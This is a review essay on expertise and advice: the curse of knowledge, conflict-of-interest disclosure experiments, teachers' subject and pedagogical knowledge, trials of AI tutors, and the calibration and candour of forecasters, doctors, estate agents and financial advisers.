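Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, argue that for one part of the problem, experts would not do better by setting their own knowledge aside. The usual explanation of the curse, that people start from what they know and don't adjust enough for what others don't know, implies that they would.

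In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one without having studied it. They did this three times, and their own score rose from 43% in the first round to 88% in the third. Another group of students, who had not studied the questions, averaged 44%. The participants' average estimate was already too high in the first round, at 53%, and rose to 57% in the third. They also became slightly worse at telling which questions others would find hard, as the correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

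Tullis and Feder attribute the fall in the correlation to a loss of evidence. Someone who struggles to name the capital of Kazakhstan has good evidence that other people will struggle too. Once she has seen the answer three times, "Astana" comes to mind almost as fast as "Paris", so she can no longer judge from her own difficulty which question others will find harder. The participants seem to have partly noticed this, because they relied less and less on how easily they could answer, but they had nothing better to rely on.

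In the fourth experiment, 352 students studied some of the answers up to three times and others not at all. Half of the students then answered each question before estimating how many other people would know the answer, which made their own knowledge harder to ignore. They relied on that knowledge more than the other half did, but were no worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. Relying less on your own knowledge therefore doesn't seem to help much unless you have some other evidence about what people know.

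This evidence is only suggestive. Both halves still gave their own experience much more weight than it deserved, so the experiment compared heavy over-reliance with slightly less of it. In another experiment, students got slightly worse at judging difficulty over the rounds even on questions whose answers they never saw, so something other than learning was partly responsible. Tullis and Feder also say that their results can't explain why people's estimates are too high on average. But the results do help explain earlier findings, which they cite, that warning people about the curse or telling them to take another person's perspective doesn't reduce it. A warned expert still has no information about what beginners know. She might get it by watching some of them try or, if she is a teacher, from years of marking their work.

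Some knowledge did help students judge what others know. They judged a question's difficulty more accurately when they had seen the correct answer than when they hadn't, presumably because a familiar answer suggests an easy question.

### Overrating one's own explanations

An expert can also misjudge what she still knows. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people how well they could explain various topics and then had them write full explanations. People were more confident about topics within their expertise, but after writing the explanations, they often found that they understood less than they had thought.

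The results depended on the kind of expertise. The first experiment used topics people knew from general familiarity, which Fisher and Keil call passive expertise. More educated people accurately judged their ability to explain these topics, while less educated people overrated theirs. In the second experiment, however, more educated people overrated their ability to explain topics from the subject they had studied at college. The third experiment traced this to people's failure to realise how much detail they had forgotten.

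A biology graduate, for instance, may remember that she once understood how cells divide and mistake this for still understanding it. She would then be unaware of her limits in the very subject on which others would consult her, though she may know that she can't explain how a lock works, because she has never felt that she could. It is less clear how far the result applies to working experts. An obstetrician who explains labour every week is unlikely to forget the details, and would soon notice if she had. She is probably more at risk of overestimating her understanding when people ask her about something she last studied for an exam.

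### Advisers with something to gain

None of these people had a reason to mislead anyone. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) gave some advisers such a reason and tested whether it helps to tell the people they advised about it.

They had 147 students play the part of either an adviser or a guesser. In each round, an adviser examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. A guesser read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, and guessed what it was worth. Guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In that case, half the guessers saw a note in large type under the advice telling them so. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which includes the experiment, gives these averages for jars worth $18.16 on average:

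| | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

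Advisers exaggerated when they had a conflict of interest, and about twice as much when the guesser knew about it. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less than guessers who didn't know.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers behaved this way. One is strategic. An adviser who expects the guesser to discount an estimate will inflate it first, as the roofer with a known bias would. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The same researchers followed up both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

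The guessers discounted the advice too little, and Cain describes another experiment that suggests why. Before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States, 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from somebody who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

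People generally undervalue jars of coins, so advisers who exaggerated sometimes came closer to the truth by accident. Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest were almost exactly right on average, at $18.14, though their individual guesses were further off. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, who guessed what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for. Only the advisers saw each house's tax valuation and the prices of comparable houses. Each pair stayed together for four rounds, and in the disclosure groups the adviser had to write out the disclosure by hand.

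The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 if they didn't disclose it and $255,000 if they did. Disclosure raised the advice by about $19,000, while guessers discounted it by only about $14,000 more. With disclosure, the guessers' average guess wasn't significantly higher, but they earned over a third less.

In *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?*, self-interested advisers more often recommended the option that benefited them, and they passed on less of the information against it. Some of this may not have been deliberate. Advisers with no stake gave that information extra importance because the client needed it, but self-interested advisers didn't. There were also signs that self-interest had distorted their memory.

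### When disclosure might help

Cain thinks disclosure should still help people who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors who deal repeatedly with the same kind of adviser. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker 2020) reviews laboratory experiments in which other researchers found benefits. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and hearers learned the true answers. Church and Kuang found the same when hearers could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting patients first.

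Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, and many suggested a figure outside it. Once the hearer learned the true value, he could be sure that his adviser had lied. But a doctor who takes consulting fees from a drug company and prescribes its painkiller may sincerely believe that it is the best treatment, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection seems right for much of medicine. It also implies that disclosure may work better where somebody will later check the advice against a clear standard.

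Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested what happens when advisers have a reputation to protect but nobody can prove that they lied. They again used jars of coins, with an adviser valuing two jars and the client choosing one to keep. The adviser earned 75 cents whenever a client picked her, and another 50 cents if the client took jar A. Clients rated advisers from one to five stars, and other clients saw the average ratings before choosing an adviser. An extra star over a rival made clients about 32 percentage points more likely to pick an adviser.

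The advisers showed no bias towards jar A without disclosure, but with disclosure they valued a jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Concern for their reputation therefore seems to have kept advisers honest until disclosure gave them an excuse. The bias was small for jars worth about $18, and it was only marginally significant in the most cautious analysis. The experiment had just 72 participants, so it adds only modest support for the original finding.

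Clients in the disclosure group were also about ten percentage points more likely to choose jar A, given the same valuations. Deck and Tracy suggest these clients may have wanted to help the adviser earn her bonus. Cain and Banker describe a similar effect from experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain. After a disclosure, people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. They feel less pressure if they can decide out of the adviser's sight. A patient whose surgeon mentions owning shares in a scanning clinic might therefore do well to decide about the scan at home.

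Evidence from outside these games is mixed. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of how health professionals declare their interests, describes an American trial in which patients received letters about their doctors' financial conflicts. The letters didn't change trust in doctors overall, but among patients who still remembered the letter three months later, about a fifth said they trusted their doctor more. The same study reports work by Sah and colleagues in which people trusted an adviser less once they knew of a conflict, even when the advice was good and the adviser's interest matched their own. Disclosure can therefore lead people to trust a candid expert less than she deserves. The exception was a doctor whom people trusted more after she disclosed that she would earn a fee from a test and then advised against it. They were right to, because her advice went against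 her financial interest.

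## Classroom studies of subject knowledge and teaching

Anyone who knows that a half and a third add up to five sixths can tell a pupil the answer, but being told doesn't teach her to add fractions. In *Teaching and Telling* (2014), the philosopher Will Small distinguishes learning from being told and learning from being taught. To learn by being told, a hearer usually only has to understand and believe what the speaker says. Teaching goes well only if the learner takes a more active part, for example by trying problems and asking about the ones that go wrong.

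Telling aims to give the hearer knowledge of a fact, whereas teaching more often aims to give understanding or skill. A long tradition in philosophy, going back to Plato, holds that nobody can pass on understanding just by stating facts, because each person has to see for herself how the facts fit together. On skill, Small (2014) argues in *The Transmission of Skill* that theories of knowledge concentrate on the learner's own practice and leave little room for what an expert's teaching contributes. Fisher and Tallant, in *Teaching and knowledge*, think that even the link between teaching and passing on knowledge is looser than people suppose.

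A teacher has to do more than an informant to fit an answer to the person asking. She has to work out what the pupil already thinks, choose an explanation and check whether it has worked. Pupils' test results give some idea of how well she has done this.

### A wrong answer about fractions

Aristotle thought that the ability to teach distinguishes a person who knows from one who doesn't. Shulman (1986) quotes him with approval in *Those Who Understand* and points out that "doctor" and "master" both originally meant "teacher". Medieval candidates for these degrees proved their mastery by lecturing and debating. Later authorities separated knowledge of a subject from knowledge of teaching. California's 1875 examination for elementary teachers gave only 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching. By the 1980s, American states were drawing up lists of teaching skills that covered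 planning, classroom management and cultural awareness but left out knowledge of the subject being taught.

Shulman thought that this separation hid a kind of knowledge that belongs to both sides. Suppose a pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A mathematician can see at once that this is wrong and show the pupil how to convert both fractions to sixths and get 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. But the pupil may copy this down and make the same mistake next week.

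When a pupil says that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, an experienced teacher recognises that he has added the tops and then the bottoms, as if a fraction were two separate whole numbers. She might ask him whether 2/5 is more or less than a half. It is less, so he can see that the method must be wrong, because he added something to a half and got a smaller number. She may also know why the method is tempting. A footballer who scores one penalty out of two on Saturday and one out of three on Sunday has scored two out of five, so adding tops and bottoms gives the right answer to a different question. A mathematician could work all this out too, but he would have to do it while the pupil waits.

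This teacher has what Shulman calls pedagogical content knowledge. It includes the most useful examples, analogies and explanations for the topics regularly taught in a subject, and an understanding of what makes each topic hard, such as the misconceptions that pupils of different ages bring to it. He suggested testing biology teachers on how young adolescents are likely to misunderstand photosynthesis and what to do about it, which would distinguish a biology teacher from someone who only has a biology degree. He still expected teachers to know at least as much biology as the graduate, including the grounds for believing the textbook's claims.

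### How much subject knowledge helps

Teachers who know their subject well may also be more motivated, or work in schools that ambitious parents choose, so it isn't enough to show that their pupils do better. Metzler and Woessmann (2010), in *The Impact of Teacher Subject Knowledge on Student Achievement*, found a way round this using data from Peru, where the government had tested sixth-graders and their teachers in both mathematics and reading. They concentrated on 4,302 pupils who had the same teacher for both subjects, in schools with only one class in that grade. They then looked at whether pupils did relatively better in the subject that their teacher knew relatively better:

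pupil's maths score − pupil's reading score = β × (teacher's maths score − teacher's reading score) + other differences between the subjects

Anything that is the same in both subjects, such as the pupil's general ability or the teacher's energy, cancels out. With all scores measured in standard deviations, β came to 0.047. This is too low because a short test measures a teacher's knowledge imprecisely, and subtracting one imprecise score from another increases the error. Metzler and Woessmann calculated that only about 46% of the variation in the teachers' score differences reflected real differences in knowledge. The corrected effect is therefore 0.047/0.46, or about 0.10. Moving a pupil from a teacher at the 5th percentile of subject knowledge to an average one would raise his score by about a sixth of a standard deviation in a year.

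In the version they published in 2012, Metzler and Woessmann found an effect of about 0.09 in mathematics and smaller effects in reading that were mostly indistinguishable from zero. The method does not separate subject knowledge from pedagogical content knowledge. A teacher who knows more mathematics than grammar has probably also learned better ways of explaining mathematics, which may account for some of the effect.

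Subject knowledge seems to matter more where teachers are short of it. Economists who made similar comparisons in African schools estimated that improving teachers' subject knowledge, with no change in their effort or teaching skill, would make up about a third of the shortfall in what children have learned after four years.

Hill, Rowan and Ball (2005), in *Effects of Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching on Student Achievement*, followed 1,190 first-graders and 1,773 third-graders at 115 US schools for a year. Their teachers, about 700 people, answered up to 30 questions on the mathematics that elementary teaching requires, such as how to show 0.65 in a diagram or assess different ways of multiplying 35 by 25. Pupils made an extra half to two thirds of a month's progress for each additional standard deviation in their teacher's score. A similar test on the teaching of reading didn't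 significantly predict progress in mathematics, which suggests that the mathematics test measured more than general teaching ability.

The benefit came mainly from not having one of the lowest-scoring teachers. In first grade, only the lowest-scoring fifth of teachers did significantly worse than the others, and above that level there was little systematic relation between what teachers knew and what pupils learned. In third grade, the lowest three tenths of teachers did significantly worse than the top four tenths. Hill and colleagues suggest that the harder content of third grade may have caused difficulty even for middling teachers. If so, the minimum knowledge a teacher needs rises with the grade.

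An outsider would have had trouble identifying the teachers with enough subject knowledge. Years of experience and the number of mathematics courses taken were almost unrelated to teachers' scores, and certification was only slightly related to them in third grade.

### Separating the two kinds of knowledge

Hill and colleagues' test mixes ordinary mathematics with mathematics that only teachers need, so it can't show which kind of knowledge was responsible. They also wrote questions about how pupils think, but these performed badly in trials and were dropped.

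A German research team measured teachers' subject knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge separately. They gave 181 secondary-school mathematics teachers two written tests with no time limit and no multiple-choice questions. The test of subject knowledge required proofs and arguments, for instance about whether 0.999… equals 1. One question on the test of pedagogical content knowledge described a pupil who doesn't understand why (−1) × (−1) = 1, and asked teachers for as many ways of explaining it as they could think of. One good answer is to write out 3 × (−1) = −3, 2 × (−1) = −2, 1 × (−1) = −1 and 0 × (−1) = 0. The results go up by one each time, so the pupil will expect the next, (−1) × (−1), to be 1. This gives the pupil a reason to find the rule sensible, although it doesn't prove it.

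The team then followed the teachers' 4,353 pupils from the end of grade 9 to the end of grade 10, adjusting for earlier attainment, mental ability and family background. The table shows standardised coefficients, also adjusted for the type of school. A coefficient of 0 means no relation.

| What the teacher's knowledge predicted | Pedagogical content knowledge | Subject knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| How much thinking the teacher's tasks demanded | 0.24 | 0.01 |
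| How well the tasks matched the grade 10 curriculum | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Help for individual pupils, as pupils rated it | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Pupils' mathematics at the end of the year | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Teachers who knew more mathematics set tasks at the right level for the grade, but their tasks demanded no more thought, and their pupils didn't find them any more patient or any better at explaining. Teachers with more pedagogical content knowledge did better on all these measures. If two classes started level and their teachers differed by two standard deviations in pedagogical content knowledge, the estimates imply that the classes would end the year between 0.33 and 0.46 standard deviations apart, compared with the average pupil's progress of 0.35 over the year.

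These figures come from observing existing classes, and the two kinds of knowledge were closely related, with a correlation of 0.79, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Comparing teachers by their training shows more clearly that the two can vary separately. Teachers who had trained for academic schools had taken about a third more mathematics than those who had trained for other schools. They were ahead by 1.26 standard deviations in subject knowledge but by only 0.43 in pedagogical content knowledge. Among teachers with equal subject knowledge, those who had trained for the other schools did better on the test of pedagogical content knowledge.

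Long experience didn't seem to substitute for the training. The teachers averaged 22 years in the job, and the gaps between the groups were no narrower among those who had taught longest. Years of marking pupils' work apparently aren't enough on their own to teach every teacher which mistakes pupils usually make.

### Predicting what pupils will get wrong

Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert tested one part of pedagogical content knowledge directly. In *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, they describe giving the same 20 multiple-choice questions on physics and chemistry to 181 middle-school teachers and their 9,556 pupils. The teachers also predicted which wrong answer pupils would choose most often. One question was about what happens to the wax when a candle burns away. Only 17% of pupils knew that it turns into invisible gases, while 59% thought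 that it all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder.

On twelve of the questions, at least half of the pupils who were wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. The teachers answered 82.5% of these questions correctly but predicted the popular wrong answer only 42.7% of the time. Pupils learned more about these topics when the teacher both knew the right answer and could predict the popular wrong one. They gained little if the teacher didn't know the right answer, or knew it but couldn't predict the wrong one. On the eight questions without a popular misconception, pupils made good progress as long as the teacher knew the answer. Chen, Sonnert and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of high school life science teachers’ subject matter knowledge*, found much the same in high-school biology.

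Sadler and Sonnert conclude that a teacher has to know the science to know the misconceptions. Teachers who got a question right predicted the common student error about half the time, while those who got it wrong predicted it only about one time in nine. This gap is partly a result of how the test worked, because most teachers who got a question wrong had chosen the common error themselves, and someone who believes an answer is right can't also name it as the likely mistake.

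They also found that knowing about electrical circuits, and about how pupils misunderstand them, had little to do with how well a teacher taught chemical reactions. If the results merely reflected good teachers being good at everything, knowledge of one topic should have predicted progress in the others. About a quarter of the pupils had done badly on a few reading and arithmetic questions, and they made no significant progress with the misconceptions even when their teacher had both kinds of knowledge. They may have struggled to read the questions, or not tried very hard on a test that didn't count.

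### The expert blind spot

Knowing a subject well can also mislead people about the order in which to teach it. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino (2003), in *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers*, asked trainee teachers how difficult pupils would find various algebra problems. Suppose a waiter earns $80 in six hours, including $20 in tips, and a pupil has to find his hourly wage. She can subtract the tips and divide by six without knowing any algebra. The equation 6x + 20 = 80 is the same problem in symbols, but pupils who are just starting algebra tend to find it harder. Trainees who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to expect the equation to be easier, and to think that pupils should master equations before trying word problems.

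This is the curse of knowledge applied to a whole syllabus. A person who reads equations as easily as sentences may assume that pupils learn algebra in its logical order. However, the trainees had little classroom experience, and the study measured their opinions rather than how well their pupils learned. The German teachers who knew more mathematics also generally had more pedagogical content knowledge, so we should not conclude that knowing mathematics makes people worse at teaching it.

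### Researchers as university teachers

Professors are experts on almost any definition. In *The Relationship Between Research and Teaching*, John Hattie and Herbert Marsh (1996) combined 58 studies and found an average correlation of 0.06 between how good academics were at research and how good they were at teaching, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation. Good researchers were no worse as teachers than anyone else. But a student who chose a lecturer by publications would have done hardly better than by choosing at random, even though universities often claim that students benefit from learning from leading researchers.

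Much of this evidence relied on students' ratings, and students may rate lecturers highly for being entertaining. In *Are great teachers poor scholars?*, David Figlio and Morton Schapiro (2017) therefore followed first-year students at Northwestern University to see, among other things, how well they did in later courses in the same subject. Figlio and Schapiro too found no relation between the quality of professors' teaching and that of their research.

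Neither result means that lecturers don't need to know their subject. Every professor at a good university knows far more than an introductory course requires, so comparing them shows only what further expertise adds, which is apparently nothing. This resembles what Hill and colleagues found among first-grade teachers above the bottom fifth. It also fits Croce's view that the abilities that make someone a good researcher differ from those that help a novice.

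### Teaching the teachers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Experimental Evidence Linking Mathematics and Science Professional Development* (Lynch, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) combined 46 randomised experiments on courses for maths and science teachers. On average, the courses improved both teachers' knowledge and the quality of their lessons by about half a standard deviation. An extra standard deviation of improvement in teaching went with an extra 0.24 standard deviations in pupils' results. But courses that added more to teachers' subject knowledge or pedagogical content knowledge didn't have larger effects on pupils.

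This is a problem for the view that pedagogical content knowledge is the missing factor. The experiments randomised teachers within each course, but the courses differed in many ways, so comparing them shows only an association. Courses that aimed to strengthen teachers' knowledge also improved their lessons more than other courses did. The most likely explanation is that knowledge helps pupils only when it changes what teachers do in class, and that a course can raise teachers' test scores without changing how they teach.

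Some of what teachers need to know isn't tied to any subject. *The relevance of general pedagogical knowledge for successful teaching*, a review published by the OECD, combined 20 studies of what teachers know about teaching in general. Teachers with more of this knowledge taught better, by 0.64 standard deviations, and their pupils did better, by 0.26 standard deviations.

Subject knowledge seems to help, most of all when a teacher would otherwise know too little for the class she is teaching. It probably also limits how well she can teach, since she can't diagnose an error she believes herself. But many teachers who know their subject well still don't know how their pupils will misunderstand it, or don't use what they know.

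### AI tutors

Researchers can also study this the other way round, by taking a chatbot with a great deal of subject knowledge and changing how it teaches. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some pupils had only their notes and textbooks, some also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a version of it designed as a tutor. On the practice problems, pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than those without one, and pupils with the tutor did 127% better.

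All the pupils then took an exam without help. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the tutor did about as well.

Many pupils had simply asked the plain chatbot for the answers. The tutor had instructions to give hints instead. For each problem, its instructions also included the correct solution, the mistakes pupils usually make and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. The mistakes and advice are pedagogical content knowledge. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this knowledge, because the plain chatbot got the problems right only about half the time, so the solutions improved the tutor's subject knowledge as well. Models have since become much better at school mathematics, which should eliminate most of the errors but makes copying the answers more tempting.

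An informant who withholds an answer she knows has failed to be candid, but a teacher who does so may be doing her job, because the pupil needs to learn to find it himself. What suits the asker therefore depends on what he is trying to do. An engineer who needs a figure this afternoon is better off with a chatbot that gives her the right one, but her son may learn less by getting his homework answers from the same chatbot than by struggling with them alone.

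The tutor in Turkey neither harmed nor improved unaided results. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, got a better result with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student studied one topic in a class built around group work and problems, and another at home with an AI tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The instructors had given the tutor complete solutions and instructed it to go through them one step at a time, letting students attempt each step before helping.

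Students could also work at their own pace, which a class of that size can't offer, so part of the gain may have come from the pacing rather than the tutor's explanations. The study had no plain chatbot for comparison. Students took the tests straight after each lesson, and the advantage might have shrunk by the end of term.

School trials of AI have mostly kept a person involved. Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, studied a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. The pupils' results improved by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with those of pupils outside the programme. The comparison group had no extra lessons of any kind, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the AI.

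*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the education company Eedi, made a closer comparison, using 165 pupils at British secondary schools. An AI model drafted messages to pupils, and human tutors checked each one before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved about three quarters of the messages with little or no change. Pupils who got these messages later solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, while pupils who had chatted with a human tutor alone solved 61%. The model had been trained specifically for teaching, and the tutors used its drafts to ask more questions than they would have had time to write themselves.

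In *Tutor CoPilot*, Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that suggests to human tutors what to say next, based on how experienced teachers think through a pupil's mistake. In a trial with 1,800 American pupils and 900 tutors, pupils whose tutors had the system were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Pupils of the lowest-rated tutors gained the most, at nine percentage points. Tutors with the system asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Most of the tutors presumably knew the school mathematics already.

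## Field records of experts as forecasters, advisers and witnesses

When a commentator predicts that a government will fall, it may take five years to find out whether she was right, and by then hardly anyone remembers exactly what she said. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began recording such predictions. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers tens of thousands of forecasts made over about twenty years by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living.

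Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the experts gave each outcome a probability. On average, they scored worse than they would have if they had given every outcome a one-in-three chance.

This doesn't mean that they knew nothing. Scores of the kind Tetlock used add up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happened, so a lower score is better and overconfidence can raise it a lot. With three possible outcomes, giving each a probability of one third always scores 0.67. Suppose an expert can pick the right outcome half the time, which is much better than guessing. If she gives her favourite 80% and the other two 10% each, she scores 0.06 when she is right and 1.46 when she is wrong, an average of 0.76. If she gives her favourite 50% and the others 25% each,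 she averages 0.63, which is better than the 0.67 that someone who knows nothing can get. Her competence is the same in both cases, but in the first she overestimates it.

Tetlock's other comparisons also suggest that some knowledge helped, since the experts did much better than Berkeley undergraduates who had read a short briefing on each country. But specialists did no better on their own subject than experts from other fields who only followed the news, and simple statistical rules that extended recent trends beat them all. The worst forecasters explained most events with one big idea. They did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty, perhaps because they knew many facts they could fit to that idea. Experts whom journalists often consulted were, if anything, more overconfident than the rest.

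### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had good reasons to disagree about experts. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training with great confidence, then learned that his assessments predicted almost nothing. Klein had studied fire commanders who seemed to know what to do in a burning building without comparing options. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), they agreed that an expert's quick judgements deserve trust only if her work has stable patterns and she has had a proper chance to learn them. They also agreed that her confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

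Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, develop this into three requirements. The environment must be regular, so that what the expert sees reliably predicts what follows. Feedback must be continuous, fast and accurate. The learner must also do structured practice, usually for ten years or more. Chess satisfies all three. A roulette player gets instant, accurate feedback and can practise all night, but the game has no pattern to learn, although some gamblers believe they have found one. People can also learn false things from misleading feedback.

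Political forecasters lack the feedback they would need to learn from experience, and they may also lack patterns to learn. Waters and Gobet suggest that events several years ahead may be largely unpredictable, and that even if weak patterns exist, nobody sees enough wars or revolutions to learn them. But Tetlock's statistical rules, which extended past trends, predicted political events better than guessing. There was therefore something to learn, and the experts either hadn't learned it or had talked themselves out of using it. In other fields too, when researchers give experts and a formula the same facts about job applicants or patients, the formula usually predicts at least as well. Where the formula does better, the unpredictability of events can't fully explain the experts' errors.

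Better feedback seems to help. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on questions that mostly resolved within a year, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered thousands of volunteers. About an hour's training in reasoning with probabilities improved the volunteers' accuracy by roughly a tenth. The best volunteers, many with no special knowledge of the countries involved, remained much more accurate than the others from year to year. Their results can't be fairly compared with those of the people in Tetlock's book, because the questions were easier than long-range ones and the volunteers knew they would be scored. But the tournament is good evidence that someone can be a dependable forecaster without being an expert on the subject.

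The same expert can also be reliable on one question and not on another. Waters and Gobet cite Kahneman's example of clinical psychologists. A therapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, so she can learn what to say to him. She seldom finds out how patients are doing years later, so she has little chance to learn who will benefit from treatment in the long run. Yet she has the same qualifications for both questions and may well sound equally sure.

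### Rain and pneumonia

A source is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are the standard example. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977) compared American forecasters' stated chances of rain with how often it rained, and found that the two matched closely over most of the scale. These forecasters had to estimate the probability of rain every day, and they learned the next day whether it had rained.

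Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981) asked doctors to estimate the probability that each of more than 1,500 patients with a cough had pneumonia, then checked the estimates against X-rays. Only about a fifth of the patients given nearly a 90% chance had it. The doctors did have some knowledge, since the patients they thought more likely to have pneumonia had it more often. Some may have given high numbers because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. But a patient who heard "90%" would still have been badly misled about the chance of having pneumonia.

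An inquirer needs forecasts that distinguish between cases as well as being calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Chicago forecasters whose records Murphy and Winkler studied were useful because they also gave high chances on some days and low chances on others. The doctors had some ability to tell patients apart, but less than their numbers implied.

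### The same knowledge, with and without a stake

To study experts' candour in the field, researchers need to hold an expert's knowledge fixed while her interest in the answer changes. They can do this with estate agents, who sometimes sell their own houses. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared about 3,300 sales of agents' own houses in suburban Chicago with about 95,000 sales that agents handled for clients. The agents' own houses stayed on the market 9.5 days longer and sold for 3.7% more than clients' houses with similar recorded features.

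The commission explains why an agent might want a client to sell too soon. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, the selling agent typically kept only 1.5% of the sale price after paying her firm. On a $300,000 house, an extra 3.7% is $11,100. The client would keep about $10,400 of this after a 6% commission, while the agent would keep about $167 for another week and a half of work. An agent selling her own house has a much better reason to wait.

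A rival explanation is that agents own nicer houses. Levitt and Syverson controlled for the features in their data, but a database may not record a new kitchen or a pleasant view. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, found a similar premium of 3 to 4% in Phoenix and Atlanta, but it disappeared once they controlled for the listings' written descriptions. They reported the same conclusion in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2020), written with Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh.

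This is a serious challenge to the 3.7% figure. Agents may write better descriptions of their own houses, so allowing for the text may also remove some of the extra effort that Levitt and Syverson wanted to detect, but a phrase like "new roof" mostly reflects the condition of the house. Agents may also be more patient sellers than clients who have to move for a job. And nobody recorded what the agents said, so even a genuine premium could come from working harder on their own sales instead of giving clients bad advice. The study is therefore weaker evidence about candour than its fame suggests.

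In "Physicians Treating Physicians" (2016), Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi compared mothers who were doctors with otherwise similar mothers who were not. The doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean. If 30 in 100 other mothers had one, about 27 in 100 doctors would. Only about a quarter of the difference arose because doctors chose different hospitals or obstetricians.

Here the patient's knowledge varies, while the obstetrician's stays the same. Johnson and Rehavi also varied the obstetrician's financial incentive by including Californian hospitals whose parent organisations both insure and treat patients, so that a caesarean brings in no extra money. The incentive made a large difference to how often obstetricians performed caesareans on mothers who were not doctors, but little difference for mothers who were.

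Mothers who are doctors may want fewer caesareans, or be better at arguing with an obstetrician, and either could explain part of the gap between them and other mothers. But neither explains why the other mothers had more caesareans in hospitals where obstetricians had a financial incentive to perform them. Mothers who choose those hospitals may differ from mothers who choose the other kind, but the difference would have to be one that doesn't show up among doctors. The most natural explanation is that money influences what obstetricians recommend when the patient can't judge the recommendation. An obstetrician may still sincerely believe in what she recommends, as may the doctor who takes fees from a painkiller's maker.

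Financial advisers are easier to test, because researchers can send them invented clients. For "The Market for Financial Advice" (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar trained people to visit advisers and ask what to do with their savings. Some presented themselves as clients who chased whatever investments had recently done well, a mistake that earns advisers fees when clients keep switching funds. Others held too much of their employer's stock, and some already had a sensible mix of low-fee index funds, which track the market.

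The advisers often encouraged clients to chase returns. They also recommended actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even to clients whose cheap, diversified portfolios needed no improvement. Because the researchers had written the clients' stories, they knew roughly what good advice would have been, which is rarely possible with real clients. But they could study only the early meetings, and an adviser might say different things to a client she had known for years.

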